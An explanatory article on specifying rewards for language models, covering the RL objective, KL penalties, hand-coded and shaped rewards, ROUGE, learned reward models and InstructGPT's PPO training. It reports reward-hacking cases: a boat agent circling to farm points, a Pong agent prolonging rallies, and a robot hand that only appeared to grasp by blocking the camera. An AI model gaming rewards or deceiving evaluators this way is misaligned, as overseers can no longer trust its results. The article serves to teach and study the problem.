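# Specifying rewards for language models: natural language versus hand-coded reward functions

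## What a reward is and three ways to specify one

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a numerical score for what a system did. Training adjusts the system so that it gets higher scores more often. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the web. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but whether the continuation is helpful, true or short enough depends largely on the training that follows.

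That later stage used to be small. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reproduces estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing. The share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from about 5% at the start of 2024 to about 55% at the end of 2026, while the share for pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. Much of this computing goes into raising a number, so it matters a great deal how that number is produced. It can come from code written by a programmer, from a network that learns to predict which responses people will choose, or from a second language model that scores responses against written criteria.

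### The model as a policy

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, so a language model is already a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) uses this setup. In its example, the prompt *x* is an article of up to 1,000 words, the response *y* is a 100-word summary, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy π writes that summary given the article. The reward function *r*(*x*, *y*) takes the article and the summary and returns a number.

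One round of training goes like this. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward function scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that high scorers become more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, gives the general shape of the update. For whole responses it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

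Here θ stands for the weights. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make response *y* more likely, and Ψ is a single number that rates how good the response was. A positive Ψ makes the response more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. Then the policy samples again. The model learns from its own attempts and their scores, so nobody has to supply a correct answer.

The raw score is a poor choice for Ψ. If four summaries of one article score 6, 7, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, all the scores are positive, so the update pushes up the probability of every summary, including the worst. Over a very large number of samples, the better summaries would still become more likely and the worse ones less likely, because probabilities must sum to one. With only four samples, the update depends heavily on which summaries the policy happened to produce. Developers therefore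 subtract a baseline, such as the score this policy usually gets on this article. If the baseline is 7, the four summaries get values of −1, 0, 0 and +1. This difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response scored than expected. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise. It doesn't change the average direction of the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the particular response, because the baseline's contributions then cancel on average. Training algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the standard choice, trains an additional network to predict the score, while GRPO, a later method, averages the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

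### The objective and its penalty

Written out in full, the usual training objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward, the average score over prompts from the dataset 𝒟 and responses from the policy. The right-hand term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. The reference model, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

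Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the best possible policy under this objective as the reference model tilted by the reward. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The size of the tilt depends heavily on β. Suppose two summaries are equally likely under the reference model, but one scores a point higher. The higher-scoring summary becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 10, 2.7 times at β = 1, and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

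Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward was fitted, where the scores are still meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic in a task where people judged only whether a story continuation was happy. They also trained a model against an automatic score for positive sentiment, which did not measure whether the text was readable. Without the penalty to keep it close to the reference model, the model wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

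Many recent recipes drop the penalty. Lambert's examples include those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, as well as TMax, a recipe he worked on himself. In TMax, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also cites several works that report better performance at β = 0. Lambert's explanation is that rewards from programs that verify an answer are much less prone to over-optimisation than rewards from learned models. This is plausible for mathematics, but it less obviously applies to summaries, whose quality no program can settle.

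### Intention, specification and number

"The reward" can mean several things. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* separates the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system then does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) similarly distinguishes an ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from a design specification, which is what the designer implemented. For rewards, the design specification needs to be divided further into the specification as written, in code or in words, and the number that training computes from it.

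The instructions given to raters and the reward used in training can differ completely. Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. A code change then flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions were sound and the raters followed them, but training now favored the lowest-rated text while keeping it fluent. The model soon produced only explicit content, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

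Reward hacking is the name for what happens when training exploits a gap between intention and number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write *r*\* for the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and *r̃* for the proxy that training computes, and define the proxy gap as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

There is always some gap between *r̃* and *r*\*. Hacking occurs when training systematically shifts probability towards responses that raise *r̃* while lowering *r*\*. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a series of policies with increasing optimisation against the same learned reward. Human raters liked the summaries more at first, then less, and with the most optimisation the learned reward was negatively correlated with human preference.

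Even a carefully designed proxy can be hacked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues showing that, unless a proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, it is safe from hacking only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives a model nothing to learn from. The theorem guarantees that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, but not that a given training run will find it, so the details of each kind of specification matter.

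The definition compares the intention with the number and doesn't mention the written specification that links them. A policy can therefore hack a reward either by satisfying a specification that leaves something out or by getting a high score for a response that plainly violates the specification. Rewriting the specification helps in the first case. In the second, the specification was fine, so the designer has to repair whatever turns it into a score.

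### One task, specified three ways

Take the task of summarising an article in under 100 words without adding facts. As a coded check, a program that scores a response by fixed rules, it might look like this:

```python
def reward(article, summary):
    words = summary.lower().split()
    if not 0 < len(words) < 100:
        return 0
    source = set(article.lower().split())
    return sum(w in source for w in words) / len(words)
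```

The length rule is exact, takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. But the code replaces "without adding facts" with a different measure, the share of the summary's words that also occur in the article. If the article reports that the bank sued the minister, a summary saying that the minister sued the bank gets the maximum score on this measure, and so does the one-word summary "the".

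Even the length rule involves choices. *LARFT* (2026), a method for training models to hit a requested length, replaces pass-or-fail with a graded reward, max(0, 1 − |*L* − *c*|/*c*), where *L* is the word count and *c* the target. A graded reward can show the policy that it is getting closer to the target even when it misses. But in this task, with *c* = 100, it would give a good 50-word summary half marks, although the request allows a summary that short.

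A designer who wants to reward content as well can compare the output with a summary written by a person, usually with ROUGE, a metric that counts overlapping words and phrases. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on that reward and raised one ROUGE score on news articles from 38.30 to 41.16. But on a readability scale from 1 to 10, human raters gave the new summaries 4.18, compared with 6.76 for those from the model trained without reinforcement learning. One summary with a high ROUGE score read: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has."

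Developers can also specify the same task with comparisons. A rater sees an article about a council vote and two summaries, "The council voted 7–2 to close the library" and "The council voted to close the library because few people used it". The article gives no reason for the closure, so the rater picks the first summary. Developers then use thousands of such choices to fit a learned reward model, a network that scores any single response, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, and training with the resulting reward model produced summaries that people judged better than those produced by optimising ROUGE. Raters can respond to coverage, clarity and emphasis without anyone having to define them.

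The comparisons don't include the reason for each choice, so the network has to infer it and can get it slightly wrong. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human raters preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon's largest reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. This bias towards length would work against a 100-word limit. The comparisons also reflect the raters' habits. Ziegler and colleagues instructed their raters to mark down a summary that "includes information that doesn't appear in the text", but not to mark down copying. The resulting policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. When the team checked 30 of its news summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before training. The team suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

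The remaining option is to give the criteria to a judge, a language model prompted to score responses. The judge prompt could read:

> Read the article and the summary. Check that the summary has fewer than 100 words, makes only claims the article supports, and covers the article's main point. Invented or altered facts are the most serious fault. Score the summary from 0 to 10.

This is close to what the designer would tell a human assistant. A capable judge can notice when a summary swaps the bank and the minister, and if the policy starts copying whole sentences, the designer can quickly add a line against it without collecting new comparisons. But the prompt leaves many cases open. For example, it does not specify whether "Lyon, in France" adds a fact when the article mentions only Lyon, so the answer depends on the judge's own dispositions and may vary from one summary to the next. Wang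 and colleagues point out that such a reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, which a policy can learn to exploit during training. A large neural network is also unnecessary for counting words, which one line of code does perfectly.

Designers can mix these forms. *VerIF* (2025) combines code with a large reasoning model to verify the constraints in an instruction, sorting the constraints into hard and soft ones and using a different method for each. For the summary, the natural division is to let code count the words and let the judge check the facts. (Later systems often split the judge's part into a rubric, a list of criteria scored one by one.)

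### Text for the judge and text for the policy

The instruction "summarise this in under 100 words without adding facts" can enter training in two places. In the judge's prompt, it affects the score, which in turn affects the policy's weights. It can also go in the policy's prompt, where it is part of *x* and immediately changes what the policy writes.

Ziegler and colleagues gave the written criteria only to the human raters. Their policy saw the article followed by "TL;DR:" and nothing about accuracy. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, instead wrote constraints in plain language into the policy's prompt, verified each with a function, and used the weighted sum of the results as the reward. If the functions check only the constraints, a policy can satisfy them at the expense of a substantive answer, which *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking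 in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) treats as reward hacking.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* argues that the two kinds of text fail in the same way. A prompt captures only part of what the user intends, and an agent that follows it to the letter against that intention is, in effect, reward hacking. The parallel holds for the wording, but the pressure on the wording differs. A careless phrase in a user's prompt spoils only the answers requested with it. The same phrase in a judge prompt shapes scores across an entire training run, and the optimiser reinforces whatever the phrase lets through.

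Specifying a reward has always involved more than writing code. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the engineer's job into four steps: describing the desired behaviour, writing a program whose optimal policy would show that behaviour, training an agent, and evaluating the result. Engineers usually repeat these steps several times, with a costly training run each time. People wrote the descriptions in words long before language models could read them, as Ziegler's instructions to raters show. In which of the other steps has natural language replaced hand-written code, and which still need a program, a set of human comparisons or another training run?

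## Rewards written by hand as code, before 2018

For most of the history of reinforcement learning, engineers turned the description of a task into arithmetic themselves. They chose quantities that a program could measure, gave each one a weight, trained an agent on the weighted sum, watched what went wrong and revised the weights. An agent is a policy that acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot on a map. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training raises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time:

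$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) writes a hand-coded reward as $r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where ξ is the agent's trajectory, φ(ξ) lists its measured features (such as the number of grass squares crossed) and *w* holds the weights. In one experiment, the designer wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass, and codes this as +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Wanting the robot to keep off the grass determines the order of these numbers but not their sizes, and how long a detour the robot will make to avoid one square of grass depends on the sizes. Ibrahim et al. (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing RL Applications*, give a simpler example of +10 for reaching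 the goal and −1 for every other step.

The method was attractive because the programmer didn't need to know how to do the task. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle from only a penalty for falling over. The agent received the bicycle's tilt, how fast the tilt was changing and the position of the handlebars, and it could turn the handlebars or lean. In one run, none of the first 151 rides got further than seven metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay up.

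### Bonuses for progress

A penalty for falling works because an untrained agent falls constantly and so gets plenty of feedback. But the agent may never receive a reward for reaching a distant goal. Engineers call such a reward sparse, and they often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted their agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

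Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses can be added to a reward function without changing the best policy. A lecture on their paper, Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the last move into the goal, which gives 100. Riding straight to the goal from the first position returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If each of the three earlier forward moves also earns a bonus of 3, the direct ride returns 106, but each step back and forward again adds −1 + 2 = 1. An agent that shuttles back and forth a thousand times before finishing gets 1,106, and it can always get more by shuttling longer.

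The remedy is to give every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is, and to pay the change in potential on each move from *s* to *s′*:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, with no discounting (γ = 1). A forward move between positions still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now incurs an extra penalty of 3. Stepping back and then forward therefore earns a total of −4 + 2 = −2, the same as without any bonus.

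The same cancellation happens on any trajectory. The first bonus is γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), so the two terms in Φ(*s*₁) cancel, and so on down the line:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, or the trajectory runs long enough for discounting to shrink the last potential to nothing, the discounted bonuses sum to −Φ(*s*₀). The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses add the same amount to the return of every policy. In any state *s*, the long-run value of each action falls by the same Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen points out that this shift applies to every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the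 original.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that are safe for a given task.

A potential can change the speed of learning. The ideal Φ is the best return obtainable from each state, which would make learning easy. A designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice designers estimate them. For example, on a grid where 80% of attempted moves succeed, Ng and colleagues estimated the steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for common learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same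 effect as starting the agent with Φ as its initial estimate of each state's value. A pessimistic initial estimate can make the search for the goal exponentially long. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences it encodes.

### When the underlying reward is wrong

The theorem preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with, even a bad one. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the score doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score, which researchers assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to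 catch them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This explains why the agent circled, but a potential-based reward alone would not have taught it to race. The points were the only reward, so replacing them with a potential-based bonus would have made every policy equally good. Someone would still have had to code a reward for finishing. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

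### How experts design rewards

Using a racing score that somebody else wrote as the reward is a hard case. A careful designer might do better with a simple task. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Then they watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

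The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was for it to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. Participants wrote a reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Although all the available algorithms could learn from a reward that expressed the aim directly, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, 97% of participants added shaping.

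More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. At some point, 83% of participants rated how good each state was, and the main cause of failure was doing this without working out what the ratings would add up to. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. This ranking is defensible, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 each time, just as the bicycle agent had circled to keep collecting reward. Another participant remarked that a positive reward for the hungry-only state would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state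 +0.5.

Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computational experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers recommend that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable aid to learning.

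The study used one grid and thirty participants, mostly students, so its results can't be used to estimate the error rate in professional work. But the design problem was unusually easy, with four numbers to set and a correct answer that fits on one line.

### Reading a reward as evidence

If designers make such mistakes routinely, an agent that takes the written reward literally will repeat them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer wants a robot to avoid grass and tests it on maps of grass and dirt, without thinking about lava. In deployment, the robot meets lava, for which the reward gives no sensible value, and drives straight through it.

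Their method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let *w̃* be the weights the designer wrote, *w*\* the weights that would express the real intention, and φ̃ the average features of the trajectories that *w̃* produces in the training environment *M̃*. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\kappa\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

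where κ measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible *w*\*, given the *w̃* that the designer wrote.

In the lava example, the training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the product. An intention with a weight of −100 on lava therefore explains the written reward exactly as well as one with a weight of 0. The robot learns a good deal about grass from the designer's code but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It then plans for the worst case among the plausible intentions, so it drives around the lava.

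In simulations with lava on 5% of the test map, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the reward as written. The advantage persisted when the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per square, though all the methods did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The inference also requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, and it works only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates, which is much easier to arrange for four kinds of terrain than for good prose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly.

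Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how people interpret words in context. A listener told that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. An agent that takes its reward function literally misses that kind of inference, and in 2017 researchers had to build it in by hand, for one small family of tasks.

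### Counting words

Rewards were especially hard to write by hand for text generators, because a program could measure so little of what makes a text good. Engineers usually rewarded overlap with a human-written reference instead. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, calculates the share of the output's words, word pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's word pairs that occur in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

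Suppose the reference summary is "The court rejected the appeal on Monday". A false candidate, "The court granted the appeal on Monday", matches four of the reference's six pairs of adjacent words ("the court", "the appeal", "appeal on" and "on Monday"), while a true one, "Judges on Monday turned down the appeal", matches two ("on Monday" and "the appeal").

| Candidate | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
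|---|---|---|---|
| The court granted the appeal on Monday (false) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Judges on Monday turned down the appeal (true) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 |

The true summary gets zero on BLEU because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Training a policy on any of these scores would make it more likely to produce the false summary.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used reinforcement learning to train text generators on the metrics used to evaluate them. Developers trained generators to predict the next word of human text but evaluated whole outputs with BLEU or ROUGE. Ordinary training could not optimise these metrics directly because a count of matching words has no gradient, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the score. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, a policy that began by choosing words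 at random failed to learn, so the team started from a model already trained to predict human text. They applied the reward first to the last few words of each sentence, then gradually to more of it. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU on German–English translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73.

These gains were specific to the metric. On headlines, the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the model without reinforcement learning. If training on one count of shared words can lower another, a higher score is weak evidence that the text improved. One source sentence in the test set reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. The trained model's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact. It shares no word pair with the reference, "greece risks bankruptcy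 without radical action", so it scores zero on ROUGE-2. But an accurate headline such as "greek leader warns of national bankruptcy" also scores zero, so the reward does not favor it.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, whose ROUGE-trained summaries people found so hard to read, used ROUGE-L as its reward. Five raters scored each summary of 100 articles without knowing which model had written it. Relevance, meaning how well a summary captured the important parts of the article, fell from 7.14 to 6.32 out of 10, although that is roughly what word overlap is supposed to track. The garbled summary about the Bahrain race got a ROUGE-1 score (the version that counts single words) of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the summary from the model without reinforcement learning. When the team tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length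 and often stopped abruptly. (Developers still add coded terms for length and format to other rewards.)

Paulus and colleagues got their best-rated summaries by combining the ROUGE reward with the ordinary objective of predicting the next word of the human summary. The resulting model scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the one trained on ROUGE alone, but raters gave it the highest scores for readability (7.04) and relevance (7.45). Training on human-written text kept the language sound, much as the KL penalty does in later training, so the ROUGE reward could help.

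Other researchers kept the reward and added more measures to it. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added one reward for entailment (whether one text follows logically from another) and one that gave more credit for important words. Raters judged the resulting summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier supervised model. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) combined ROUGE-L with other metrics and compared equal weights with weights learned from data. The learned weights gave ROUGE-L less influence, and the model trained with them did better.

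## Rewards learned from human comparisons, 2017 to 2023

Most readers can distinguish a true headline from a false one, but ROUGE doesn't measure that difference. In principle, a person could score every attempt in a training run, which would remove the need for a hand-coded reward function, but an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will watch. Researchers instead collected a modest number of human choices and trained a network to predict the rest.

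### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one closer to a backflip. The team fitted a reward model to the choices made so far, trained the policy to raise the predicted reward, and took new clips from the improved policy for the person to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

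The team also wrote a reward by hand for the same task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the code, which ends with this line:

```python
return backroll * (1.0 + .3 * height + .1 * vel_act + .05 * backslide)
```

The hand-coded reward for the backflip multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a sum with small weights on height, joint effort and backward movement. The code took two hours to write, and the robot trained on it did flip, though OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant". OpenAI also built the alternative, which learns from human comparisons, and its judgment covers only one task. Still, choosing the weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 is the kind of decision that designers get wrong, and the person comparing clips didn't have to make it.

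Christiano and colleagues then tried eight simulated robotics tasks, hiding each task's coded reward from the agent. Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the coded reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's score, because the raters shaped the reward by favoring any progress towards passing another car, without having to write a potential function.

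### Turning choices into scores

The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. To get scores out of comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

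If the scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in two players' Elo points predicting how often one beats the other. (For video clips, *r* is the sum of the rewards at each step of the clip.)

Developers fit the reward model by making the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. If *y_w* is the response the rater chose and *y_l* the one the rater turned down, the loss is

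$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the other, it gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response that was not chosen. A mistaken ranking therefore has a larger effect than a correct one (73% against 27% in this example).

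The loss depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 1 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 102. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the model can add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. A summary that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary of another article that scores 3. Developers usually shift the scores to a convenient zero. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0. The per-prompt constants hardly matter for training, since subtracting a baseline for each prompt removes them. But the scores don't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms, because a rater who picks the better of two terrible answers produces the same data as one who picks the better of two excellent answers.

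The model also implies that raters almost never pick the worse option when the gap in reward is wide. Real raters sometimes do, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that each choice had a 10% chance of being random.

They also found that raters had to keep supplying comparisons throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the policy exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. New comparisons can correct such behaviour once it appears, but only if the rater can see what is wrong. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers had to add visual cues to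 help raters judge depth.

### From clips to summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, but their policy learned to copy whole sentences because their raters liked copying. Stiennon and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the raters were judging. They trained their own raters, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept measuring agreement. They also had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities the raters would have missed if they had read the post first.

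"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) built its reward model from a language model already trained to write summaries, with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next token. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model had learned about text. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. ROUGE scores barely change with errors of this kind.

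Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the rate was 43%. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the rate for the team's larger comparison-trained policy by about five percentage points, to around 65%. That policy also did well on news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

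### InstructGPT and PPO

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summarising to whatever customers asked of OpenAI's GPT-3, including brainstorming and answering questions about code. They trained the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three stages.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised stage used around 13,000 prompts.
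2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, and the team fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The imitation model became the policy, and the team trained it against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human answers at all.

For the third stage they used PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues had introduced in 2017. The reward model scores only finished responses, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. To do this, it trains an additional network, called a value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, if the prediction rises from 5 to 6 when the policy adds a token, that token gets an advantage of 1.

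Generating responses with a large model is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy has already moved away from the one that wrote the responses, and the batch becomes a less reliable guide. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

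where *A* is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 12%. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 8%. The policy then writes a new batch, and the limits start again from its new probabilities. Clipping keeps each round of updates small, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the supervised model.

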